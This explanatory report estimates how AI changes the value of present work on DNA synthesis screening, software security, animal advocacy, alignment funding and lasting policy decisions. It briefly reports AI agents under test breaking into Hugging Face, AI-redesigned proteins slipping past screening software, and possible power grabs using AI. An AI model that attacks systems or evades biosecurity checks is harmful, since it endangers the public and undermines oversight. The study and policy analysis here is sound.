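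The AI group did show some signs of an advantage. 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and its completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a further analysis that they had not planned in advance, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

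The trial gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, so it tested knowledge and skill but not access to materials, which is the step that screening protects. If AI barely improves novices' skill, it also barely increases the value of screening against novices.

This could change with better models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND studied the participants' conversations with the AI systems. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on experience was not the only barrier. Developers can probably correct bad advice sooner than a beginner can learn to handle delicate equipment. Automation may also reduce the need for that skill. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an experiment in which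 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

People with more resources than the trial's novices may also gain more from AI. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. More help for such groups would raise the risk, but it might add less to the value of screening, since a group with money and staff is harder for a supplier to stop.

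Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how the trial changed their views. Before seeing the result, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Among the 65 who answered again afterwards, the median forecast risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median forecast risk rose to 0.7%. It was 1.3% if half the AI group succeeded and 0.3% if 5% did.

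A tenfold rise in success would therefore raise the risk only a little more than fourfold. That fits the chain in which novices have more trouble getting materials, though forecasters could have had other reasons, such as believing that few novices want to cause an epidemic. Some of the risk also comes from laboratory accidents, which AI help for novices may not affect much.

These forecasts give a rough estimate of m for screening. The median forecaster expected the AI group's success rate to reach 11% if someone repeated the trial in 2030. Linear interpolation between the forecasters' answers for 5% and 25% gives a yearly risk of about 0.42% at that success rate, which is 1.4 times the risk at 5%. If screening removes a fixed share of the risk, its value also grows by a factor of 1.4. The earlier survey's jump from 0.3% to 1.5% would instead give a factor of 5. The lower figure is better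 supported, because those forecasters had seen what beginners achieve in a real laboratory. But it could soon be too low, since the trial used models from mid-2025 and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast test scores rise.

### Where the rules on synthetic DNA stand

The value of more work on screening also depends on how much screening already happens. The US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how an executive order reversed that requirement in 2025. The reversal left the next step uncertain.

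The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and use software verified by NIST, a federal standards agency, to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

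Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside it. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cited an expert estimate in February that 20% of synthetic DNA orders went unscreened. Gammack, who runs a company that sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening leaves such a gap because checks cost money and delay orders, so a supplier that skips them may win the sale.

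Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law that covers every supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening. According to ChinaTalk, the heads of the main AI companies also signed. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, where an American law would not directly apply. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. The EU's proposal is part of a wider biotechnology law, and Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026) reported that full negotiations on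 it had not yet begun.

Gaps in screening leave more risk than average coverage suggests, because a person refused by one supplier may try another. Suppose a person approaches three suppliers at random, and those that screen never make a mistake. If no suppliers screen, the person is certain to find one that doesn't. The chance is still 99.9% if 10% of suppliers screen, but it falls to 49% at 80% coverage, 27% at 90%, and zero at 100%. Each equal increase in coverage is therefore worth more than the one before.

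Reporting changes this calculation, because the new policy requires verified screeners to report flagged orders to federal authorities. If the first flagged order ends the attempt, a person facing 80% coverage has a 20% chance of success instead of 49%. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. The funder wants more than 80% of companies to screen, 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough secrecy that a bad actor can't tell which companies are lax. If coverage and accuracy are independent, companies that just met the first two goals would stop about 72% of first attempts.

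Even complete screening would leave other dangers. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy, 王 (2026) writes that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She also notes that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older benchtop machines but doesn't require them to. She still considers screening necessary, but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

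### Software security and the order of events

An AI system that can find flaws in software helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. So AI can raise the value of security work done today or make it redundant, depending on who gets the ability first and how fast each side can act on it.

Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious flaws, and a new AI tool can find them all. Attackers with the tool can exploit any flaw that is still open, while defenders with the tool can repair 300 a month. An engineer repairs ten of the flaws by hand before either side has the tool. Her work can be measured in flaw-months, where one flaw-month means that one flaw is open to attackers for one month. Without AI, attackers would have discovered 5% of the flaws and used each for a year, so her repairs would have saved 10 × 5% × 12, or 6 flaw-months. The table shows what the same ten repairs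 save once the tool exists. (All the figures are again invented.)

| Who gets the tool first | Total exposure without her repairs | Exposure her repairs save | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders, by three months | 17 flaw-months | 3 flaw-months | 0.5 |
| Both at the same time | 1,667 flaw-months | 33 flaw-months | 5.5 |
| Attackers, by three months | 4,667 flaw-months | 63 flaw-months | 10.5 |

With a three-month lead, the defenders repair 900 flaws before any attack and the other 100 within ten days. That makes the engineer's early repairs worth half as much as they would be without AI. If the lead is longer than three and a third months, the defenders repair everything in time and her work saves nothing. If attackers go first, her repairs become more than ten times as valuable, because attackers would otherwise have months to use the ten flaws she repaired.

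There is evidence of progress on both sides. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in 2026 that AI was quickly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ChinaTalk cites the break-in as one reason more people now think the risks from advanced AI are real.

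AI can help defenders by making large repairs cheaper. Programmers often know that an old program needs rewriting but can't afford to do it. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in July 2026 suggests that AI can reduce the cost of such work. But one program ported by a skilled developer is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or a water company could replace its old systems. AI companies have also started programmes that give defenders early access to powerful models, so that they can make repairs before attackers get similar models.

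A repair also protects people only after they install it. Suppose defenders get the tool three months before attackers, but users install just 100 repairs a month. When attackers get it, 700 flaws are still open. If users have already installed the engineer's ten early repairs, those repairs save about 70 flaw-months, nearly twelve times their value without AI. So searching for flaws by hand may become less valuable, while faster updates, replacement of old equipment and reliable backups become more valuable.

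In one small biosecurity case, defenders acted first. A study in *Science* in October 2025, described in the Hindustan Times article, found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before it appeared. But updating software at a few companies is much easier than vaccinating a population or rewriting a country's laws.

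*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a general reason to expect defenders to fall behind where they rely on such slow steps. It argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, including new weapons, while human decisions and institutions speed up much less. It compares this to a century in which technology advanced as usual but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If that is right, AI raises the value of slow preparations most, provided people can finish them before the danger grows. The same test applies to preparations for nuclear war and other catastrophes.

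### When the extra value disappears

AI may make it possible to bypass the step that a project protects. In the chain with knowledge at 10%, the yearly risk is 0.5%, and halving access to materials removes 0.25 points. If 60% of that risk moves to routes that don't need the restricted materials, the project affects only the remaining 0.2% and removes 0.1 points, so its m falls from 5 to 2. If more than 80% of the risk moves, the project is worth less than it was before AI, even though the total risk is much higher.

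Protection that works against every route doesn't have this weakness. Vaccines and hospital preparations that halved the harm from any outbreak would keep their full value however it began. They could still be a worse choice if they cost far more than screening, so Gronvall's argument is a reason to spread effort across several defences, including screening.

Defence may also become automated. A *Wired* report in the Homeland Security Newswire list describes Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If tools like this work well, they could replace much of today's research on screening software. The earlier discount for later solutions would therefore apply here too, and much more to the researcher who improves the software than to the official who gets suppliers to use it.

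New funding can cancel the gain even if the danger grows as expected. When a problem gets worse, other people pay for work on it, which lowers the marginal value of further work. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is worth half as much when total spending doubles. If AI makes each unit of protection five times as valuable and total spending also grows fivefold, an extra dollar does as much good as before. If spending grows tenfold instead, an extra dollar does half as much good as before.

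These effects multiply. If a project has an m of 5 but 60% of the risk bypasses it, the factor falls to 2. If spending on the field then doubles, it falls to 1. A donor who looked only at the growing danger would overestimate the value of her grant fivefold. She should count the spending she expects in the field over the period when her grant will matter, which may include donations from the boom in AI wealth that Conrad's fellow funders are preparing for.

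Public attention doesn't always bring money where it is needed. The new American policy gives NIST a lot to do in a short time, and NTI notes that its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". In the Chinese report, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts whether the money will come. Donating to a campaign for rules on federal grantees would now achieve little because those rules already exist, but helping to test the screening software could be worth more than it was a year ago.

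Logarithmic returns may also be the wrong assumption for screening. In the example with three suppliers, raising coverage from 80% to 90% reduced the chance of finding a lax one by 22 percentage points, and raising it to 100% reduced the chance by another 27. If both steps cost the same, each dollar does more good in the second step. But the last suppliers may be the hardest to reach, especially if they are in countries with no such law. If the second step costs twice as much as the first, each dollar spent on it does less good.

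## Could AI end factory farming or enlarge it, and what follows for animal advocacy now?

AI could help end factory farming, which keeps animals in crowded conditions to produce food cheaply, or it could make factory farms more profitable and spread them to new places. People disagree about which will happen. In the formula N + (1 − d)(1 − q)mL, the possibility that farms close raises q, because closure would make reforms to them redundant. The possibility that farms spread can raise m, because each reform would then protect more animals.

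### Cheaper substitutes and richer consumers

Lewis Bollard was director of farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, when Patel (2025) interviewed him for *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*. In an older newsletter, *What could AI mean for animals?*, Bollard saw more room for AI to improve alternative proteins, the foods that replace animal products, than to improve farms. He argued that AI can make factory farming "only so much more efficient" because the animals will always limit what a farm can do. A company that makes food from the cells of animals, plants or fungi has far more freedom, and AI could help it find combinations that taste better.

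The costs of fish and shrimp farming give a rough idea of that limit. In the Rethink Priorities study *How AI is affecting farmed aquatic animals*, Williamson, McAuliffe and McKay (2025) collected cost breakdowns for five kinds of intensive farm. Feed made up 47% of costs for Norwegian salmon and 69% for shrimp in central Vietnam, while labour made up 9% and 2%. If AI removed all the labour costs and a tenth of the feed costs, total costs would fall by 14% for the salmon and 9% for the shrimp, and by at most 21% on any of the five farms. That would matter a great deal to a farmer, but a cheap substitute could still compete with the product on price.

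So far there is no such substitute for most meat. Bollard pointed out that AI works best with large amounts of data, but that little exists on alternative protein ingredients and start-ups protect what they have with patents and trade secrets. Funding is also shrinking. The AgFunder trade newsletter *$35m for binding proteins* reported that an insolvency filing showed rising costs and a stalled scale-up at Believer Meats, a cultivated-meat company. Another issue, *India agtech will IPO*, listed a report that funding for alternative proteins fell by 20% in 2025, to less than $1 billion for the first time in seven years.

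These setbacks are weak evidence about what much better AI could invent, but they mean fewer companies will be ready to turn an invention into food. If returns to funding are logarithmic, a 20% fall in total funding also makes an extra dollar worth 25% more. A donor who expects AI to solve the science might therefore still fund the factories and approvals needed to put it to use.

The other hopeful argument is that AI will make people so rich that they no longer need the savings from factory farming. Bollard was unconvinced, because humanity already has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. People also tend to buy more meat as they escape poverty, so growth could increase the number of farmed animals long before it made anyone rich enough to ignore food prices.

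### More profitable farms and old habits

Bollard was pessimistic about the near term because of how the meat industry has treated earlier inventions. It quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which cut costs, but largely ignored in-ovo sexing, which identifies male chicks before they hatch so that hatcheries don't have to kill them. His examples of AI on farms include a system that warns farmers when chickens make distress calls, but he thought many more products are designed to raise output. One from Microsoft helped a shrimp producer raise output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the shrimp more closely.

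AI may also favour the companies that already dominate animal farming. *Incumbents might be replaced during AI takeoff* uses the business theorist Clayton Christensen's idea of a "sustaining innovation", a technology that existing firms can adopt to strengthen their position. Animal farming needs a lot of capital and sells products that are hard to tell apart, so the leading companies have rarely changed. A meat company can buy feeding software from a supplier and keep its slaughterhouses, brands and customers.

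Even a single tool can both help and harm animals. About half of farmed shrimp may die before slaughter. If a disease-control tool raised survival from 50% to 75%, a farm could produce the same harvest from a third fewer young shrimp, and fewer would die of disease. But the tool would also make shrimp cheaper to produce. If sales then grew by more than half, farms would raise more young shrimp than before. Farmers may also stock healthier shrimp more densely, which could make the survivors' lives worse.

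### What AI does on farms today

Williamson and her colleagues spent about 115 hours looking for companies that sell AI tools to fish and shrimp farms, and found 91. Of these, 59% offered tools for managing stock and growth, such as cameras that estimate the total weight of fish in a cage. 45% worked on health and disease, and 38% on feeding. Many companies worked in more than one of these areas. The researchers included only products that could affect the animals' welfare, for better or worse, so the count indicates how much activity there is but not whether the tools help the animals.

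Most of the tools are for valuable species. Salmon and shrimp tied for the most mentions by companies, while only two companies mentioned carp, which make up about a quarter of the world's farmed aquatic production by weight. The search found just three companies based in China, which produces more than half of the total, but Williamson and her colleagues searched only in English and may have missed Chinese firms.

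In *How AI is Affecting Farmed Aquatic Animals*, Williamson, McAuliffe and Moulange (2026) found AI deployed on farms in 71 countries, but experts estimated that only about 15% of salmon producers and fewer than 10% of shrimp producers use any. Among the top producers, the figures were about 75% for salmon and 25% for shrimp. The main obstacle was doubt about whether the tools pay for themselves. Automated feeders can also malfunction; one switched on in the early hours and dropped 11 tons of feed into a single cage.

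These estimates come from interviews with three experts, only one of whom specialises in shrimp. That expert thought AI could cover more than 70% of Ecuador's farmed shrimp area within five years, partly because large producers are buying smaller ones and installing the same technology everywhere. Underwater microphones now let feeders respond to the clicks shrimp make as they eat, and the expert said producers without AI feeding find it increasingly hard to compete. So the tools that spread first are those that lower costs, as we would expect from Bollard's history.

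Some AI tools may still help the animals. Norwegian rules require salmon farms to count lice by hand on at least 20 fish per site each week, which means taking the fish out of the water. Cameras can count lice without touching the fish, and the authorities have already exempted many farms from manual counts. But cameras can protect welfare only if someone knows what to look for. Food Tank's *Aquaculture is expanding fast* (2025) cites a 2021 assessment that found no welfare research on 231 farmed aquatic species, which account for nearly half of the animals in aquaculture. Basic research on those species could become more useful as monitoring gets cheaper, provided farmers have a reason to act on the findings.

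### Will farms outlast the AI transition?

All of this concerns AI as a farm tool. Transformative AI could change much more, and advice to animal advocates depends heavily on whether farms, companies and laws would still resemble today's afterward.

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West expect little in the world to be the same by about 2035. They think some new technology will probably replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen. Yet they conclude that radical changes to the animal welfare field are not yet warranted, because they found few projects that would predictably help animals in a world that different. They recommend more research and flexible preparation. They ask readers to treat the review as rough notes, since they spent only about three days on it and both mostly work on AI.

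Jamie Harris, who moved from animal advocacy towards AI safety, writes with more urgency in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025). He lists several possible responses, from faster welfare reforms to work on AI itself, and mostly leaves open which is best. The only one he rejects is carrying on as if nothing were happening. His practical advice is closer to Vaintrob and West's than the difference in tone suggests, because he also wants advocates to stop relying on slow projects whose results AI may undo. But he is more willing than they are to bet on shaping what happens after transformative AI arrives.

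A more radical view is that this whole discussion is moot because no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farming. Either AI progress slows or stops, or superintelligent AI transforms everything. An AI that could build self-replicating space probes could easily develop cultivated meat, and it would campaign and lobby better than any person. On this view, it makes no sense to imagine AI solving the science of cultivated meat while the farm lobby of 2026 still blocks its sale.

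That is a good objection to plans that assume AI will transform only science. But the claim that no middle ground is plausible seems too strong. Capable AI could exist for several years before it displaced farms everywhere. Aquaculture alone raises hundreds of billions of animals a year, so even a short delay would matter. Ordinary advocacy can also be worthwhile under the radical view. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress stalls should still count half of a reform's later benefits, plus everything it achieves before transformative AI.

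### Welfare campaigns

A cage-free campaign persuades a company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Its value depends on how long the company's pledge protects them. One estimate for Anima International, the charity that commissioned the review, was that pledges in Poland stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West used a schedule that allows for AI and got 9 years. If a pledge spares the same number of hens every year, the shorter period reduces its value to about a quarter.

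They suggested that even a simple discount of 10% a year would be better than none. If a pledge starts now and has a 10% chance of becoming irrelevant each year, it provides an expected 9 years of protection (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on). If it takes four years to come into force, it provides 5.9. A law that takes eight years provides 3.9, so it would have to protect 2.3 times as many animals as the immediate pledge to do as much good.

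Harris warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years, so advocates who want quick results should look for something faster. He mentions the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works directly with farmers on more humane slaughter. But he likes prioritizing quick results least of the strategy changes he discusses, because he thinks ending factory farming before transformative AI arrives matters far more in the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years.

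In a comment on the review, Bollard questioned the heavy discount. He asked what would happen to a McDonald's cage-free pledge in six possible versions of 2050. The pledge is irrelevant if there are no physical humans, if food has changed completely, or if people no longer want McDonald's. It still matters if McDonald's survives a radical change, if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or if AGI never arrives. He saw no obvious reason to think the first three more likely than the last three. If the two groups are equally likely, half of the pledge's value in 2050 would remain.

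West replied that a rise of about 40% in egg prices is already enough of an excuse for companies to abandon their pledges, and that upheaval of the entire global order would be a much better one. He also doubted that battery cages would still be the most profitable way to produce eggs in a world where McDonald's needs no staff. Whatever replaced them might be even crueller, and a pledge about cages wouldn't cover it.

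Whether companies keep their pledges may matter more than whether AI ends or enlarges factory farming. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI ends factory farming, and that it otherwise increases the number of animals by half. A reform's later benefits are then worth 0.6 × 1.5, or 90%, of what they would be without AI's effect, so the two possibilities nearly cancel out. If companies also drop half of their pledges in the cases where farming grows, the figure falls to 45%. Advocates could write pledges that refer to the animals' condition and not just to cages, or put more effort into enforcement now.

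### Bans on future farming, and bans on its replacement

An industry that doesn't exist yet is usually easier to stop, because it has no workers, investors or lobbyists to defend it. Harris suggests campaigning for laws against factory farms on other planets. A nearer-term target might be barns that AI runs without people, or the farming of a new species that AI makes profitable.

Suppose the technology that such a ban covers would reach farms in six years, there is a 30% chance that it would spread without a ban, and the law has a 10% chance of losing its force each year. The ban then provides an expected 9 × 0.9⁶ × 0.3, or about 1.4, full years of protection. To do more good per dollar than a pledge that starts today, it would need to protect more than six times as many animals or cost less than a sixth as much. This is possible, since an early ban may be very cheap.

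Vaintrob and West are sceptical of campaigns against harmful uses of current AI on farms, because the lobbying would take years and the techniques may soon be out of date. They are more interested in laws that could preserve farming after people stop wanting it. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, has instructions to buy surplus farm products, so farmers can earn money from animals that nobody wants to eat. Bollard's view gives more support to banning future methods, since he takes seriously worlds in which farms and companies persist. It would favour bans on methods that push animals beyond their present limits, such as breeding chickens to grow even faster. On the radical view, a ban matters only if AI stalls, because otherwise present laws would no longer bind anyone.

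The meat industry can also use bans. Harris cites the risk of an EU-wide ban on cultivated meat, which could last for decades. Preventing such a ban is the kind of regulatory work that Conrad expects to become more valuable if AI speeds up the science. This work is also fairly useful across the forecasts, since it helps if the science succeeds slowly without transformative AI. However, it does little if the science fails or AI makes the law irrelevant.

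### Influencing how AI systems treat animals

If AI will make or guide many decisions about animals, advocates could try to influence the AI directly. Bollard wanted AI companies to adopt principles that cover all sentient beings, to include animals when they train their models, and to refuse to work for factory farms. When he wrote, none of the leading companies' missions or principles he checked mentioned animals, but Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, now does. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, notes that the constitution lists animal welfare as one value among many, and he doubts that an AI following it would ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it serves.

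Other groups work on the training process. Harris mentions Compassion in Machine Learning, which creates artificial training data to make models more sympathetic to animals, and Sentient Futures, which promotes tests of how models treat them. He warns that clumsy efforts could alienate AI researchers or make models so insistent about animals that the public turns against the idea.

Vaintrob and West doubt that changes to today's models will carry over to much more powerful ones, which companies may train quite differently. Economic pressure may also matter more than an AI's values, just as it may put a farmer who cares about animals out of business. The wrong values could also do harm. If farming would otherwise have disappeared, an AI with fixed ideas about how to treat hens might keep them on farms in order to treat them that way. Vaintrob and West prefer to give AI general concern and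 good moral reasoning. They would support well-placed people doing this work but would not move money to it from other promising projects.

People who hold the radical view think AI's values matter far more than any farm policy, and some of them would rather delay AI. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* includes the argument that animal activists should campaign for a pause in AI development, because they will probably lose all power after AGI and nobody can yet predict whether AGI would be good for animals.

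### A cost model of two kinds of alignment work

People who care about animals could work on AI alignment in general or on making sure an aligned AI cares about animals. Dickens (2026), an independent researcher, compares the two in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*. He defines general alignment as getting a superintelligence to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. In his model, the animal-focused work helps only if someone solves general alignment and the resulting AI would otherwise have been bad for animals.

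He puts the chance of solving alignment at 12%, based on guesses about how much it will cost and how much people will spend. He gives aligned AI a 70% chance of being good for animals by default, either because it extends human compassion to them or because it reorganises the Earth in a way that ends wild animal suffering. He estimates that aligning AI to animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper than solving alignment, and almost nobody has spent money on it. He also assumes that each dollar spent on it attracts others to the field, which multiplies its effect by 1 to 10. He applies no such multiplier to general alignment because it is already well known.

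A short calculation comes close to Dickens's results. His first is that a dollar makes 1.7 times as much progress on alignment to animals as on general alignment, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1. If the two ranges are lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), their averages are about 12 and 4. Multiplying these by the 12% chance that alignment succeeds and the 30% chance that animals need the extra work also gives about 1.7.

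His second output compares only the benefits to animals. General alignment also helps them, because the aligned AI will probably treat them well. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad outcome −0.04, roughly the average of Dickens's range, then solving general alignment is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.04, or 0.69, to animals. Turning the bad outcome into the good one is worth 1.04. Multiplying 1.7 by the ratio of 1.04 to 0.69 gives about 2.6. Dickens's simulation gives 2.7, with a 90% interval from 0.34 to 7.9.

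The next table changes one input at a time. All the rows use the same averages, and a figure above 1 favours work on animals.

| Input changed | Benefit to animals per dollar, relative to general alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Field-building multiplier fixed at 1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of solving alignment raised to 20% | 4.4 |
| Aligned AI 80% likely to be good for animals | 1.5 |
| Aligned AI 90% likely to be good for animals | 0.7 |
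| Bad outcome as bad as the good one is good | about 9 |

Dickens reports that general alignment becomes 1.5 times as good for animals when the multiplier is 1. The result reverses when the average multiplier falls below about 1.5. He chose the range of 1 to 10 by intuition, so the conclusion depends on a number for which he has no data.

The 70% is also a judgement. Dickens gives a 30% chance to futures in which people have time to find a deep solution to alignment, and thinks such a solution would have an 80% chance of being good for animals. He gives a 15% chance to futures in which something like current techniques works, and thinks the odds of a good outcome for animals would then be even. The weighted average is 70%. But if people always succeeded in those futures, the chance of solving alignment would be 45%, far above the model's 12%, and the advantage of animal work would rise to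 about 10. More time doesn't guarantee success, so the figures don't strictly conflict, but they leave a lot of room for disagreement.

Dickens is most uncertain about how bad the bad outcome would be. If it were more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good outcome is good, solving alignment alone would make things worse for animals on average, and a ratio of benefits would no longer make sense. A future that spread wild animal suffering across space might be that bad. In his model, Dickens also treats misaligned AI as neither good nor bad for animals, though it could be either.

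### What the intervals mean for a decision

The intervals reflect Dickens's uncertainty about his inputs, unlike a trial's confidence interval, which narrows as researchers recruit more people. They also leave out errors in the model's structure. For example, he gives every dollar an equal share of the credit for solving a problem, but a donor needs to know what one more dollar would add.

Both intervals include 1, so either kind of work could be better. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is about a 70% chance that work on animals does more for animals per dollar. The chance that it makes more progress per dollar is only slightly better than even. The average is still 1.7 because a few very favourable cases pull it up. A donor who accepts the inputs and cares only about expected benefits to animals should still choose the animal work. Waiting for a narrower interval would help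 only if research could estimate the inputs more precisely. The easiest input to study is probably the effect of early grants on later funding.

A donor who also cares about people has to count general alignment's benefit to them. The two options are equally good if that benefit is 1.7 times its benefit to animals, and general alignment is better if the benefit to people is larger than that. For someone choosing a career, a difference of this size could easily matter less than which job she would be good at.

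Dickens already believed that campaigning for a pause in AI development was better than additional alignment research. Because his model didn't show a dramatic advantage for work on animals over alignment research, he concluded that a pause campaign is probably better than work on animals too. For someone who counts only effects on animals, this follows only if a pause campaign is more than 2.7 times as good as alignment research, and his model doesn't estimate that ratio.

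## Which decisions made now matter more because AI will carry them forward?

Advocates who try to influence how AI systems treat animals are betting that an early choice will still have effects when AI is far more capable. People who work on AI laws, on treaties or on who runs the leading AI companies are making a similar bet. If they are right, AI raises the value of their work without making any problem worse, because the same decision shapes more of the future.

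The value of influencing a decision is the product of three quantities: how much the work changes the probability of the better outcome, how much better that outcome is each year, and how many years the difference lasts. Suppose a campaign for a law limiting police surveillance raises the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. If passed, the law would make life in the country better by 10 units a year for 20 years, until a later government repeals it. The campaign is then worth 0.02 × 10 × 20 = 4 units.

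AI could raise both the yearly value of a law limiting surveillance and the number of years it lasts. If software could watch every citizen at once, the law might be worth 30 units a year. If the police relied on automated systems that obey the law, it might last 60 years. But when a decision matters more, more people with money and power try to influence it, so a campaign for the law may change its chance of passing by less.

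| | Change in probability | Benefit per year | Years | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 points | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| With AI, same influence | 2 points | 30 | 60 | 36 |
| With AI, strong opposition | 0.5 points | 30 | 60 | 9 |
| With AI, overwhelming opposition | 0.1 points | 30 | 60 | 1.8 |

AI makes the campaign nine times as valuable if the campaigners keep all their influence. It raises the campaign's value as long as they keep more than a ninth of that influence, and lowers it if they keep less.

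How long a decision lasts depends mostly on the chance each year that someone reverses it. A cage-free pledge that has a 10% chance of becoming irrelevant each year gives an expected 9 full years of protection. A 1% chance would give 99 years, and a 0.1% chance would give 999. A decision that is very hard to reverse can therefore be worth about a hundred times as much as one that people often reconsider.

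### Problems that arrive before AI can solve them

Even a decision with very high stakes may be worth postponing if AI will help people decide better later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the view, which Albert also holds, that people should work on alignment now and leave other problems to aligned superintelligence.

They accept this for some tasks, such as searching for new drugs by hand when AI will soon do it faster. They also expect nanotechnology, and technology that changes people's preferences, to come late in the AI transition, so they see limited value in preparing for either now. They would still like a few people to learn about both, because either could affect other problems.

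Other problems may arrive before AI can help with them. For example, AI that can mislead millions of people might come before AI that can help governments deal with it. A small group of politicians or executives might use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since it is easier for AI to assist people who already hold power.

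Superintelligence would not remedy such a power grab, because the people who carried it out would control the superintelligence too. Work to prevent one should therefore have a low chance of redundancy (q), though it could still fail or address a danger that never arises.

Sometimes people can postpone such decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, either for a time or unless there is wide approval. Governments could then decide how to share the resources there later, with much better AI advice.

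### Precedents and slow institutions

Even when a problem comes late, people may be able to influence it only early on. After that, affecting the decision becomes impossible or much harder.

Some decisions made now matter more because early rules become precedents. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, governments were still working out norms for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Those norms could affect how many drones countries build once AI makes drone armies far more powerful. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

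Another reason is that building institutions and replacing leaders takes time. Superintelligence might draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it. If the AI transition ran from mid-2029 to mid-2032, American voters would have chosen the president for all of it in November 2028. Anyone who wanted a more responsible person in that office would have to act before that election. The chief executives of AI companies can also stay for years, and finding a successor can take months.

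Leaders will also have to learn quickly. If history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Leaders who already understand the issues and have agreed when to act would need less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

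The same event would weaken the researchers' own bargaining power. AI companies currently depend on them, so a large group could put pressure on the companies by refusing to work for any that crossed certain lines. Once AI can do the research, their refusal will matter much less. This opportunity has a clearer end than most, although nobody knows when it will come.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

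Rivals may agree to share power while each could still lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything.

A guaranteed 20% of resources and a 20% chance of getting everything give the same expected share, so the argument for the guarantee depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a country values resources by their square root, so four times as much is only twice as good. The guarantee is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2. A leader who valued every extra unit equally would be indifferent, and one who cared mainly about dominating the rival might prefer the gamble.

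The agreement also depends on how confident the two sides are. If each puts its own chance of winning at 50%, each should accept any guaranteed share above 25%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If each puts its chance at 75%, each wants at least 56%, and no division can satisfy both. With these preferences, a deal becomes impossible once both sides put their chances above about 71%, which could happen well before either country wins.

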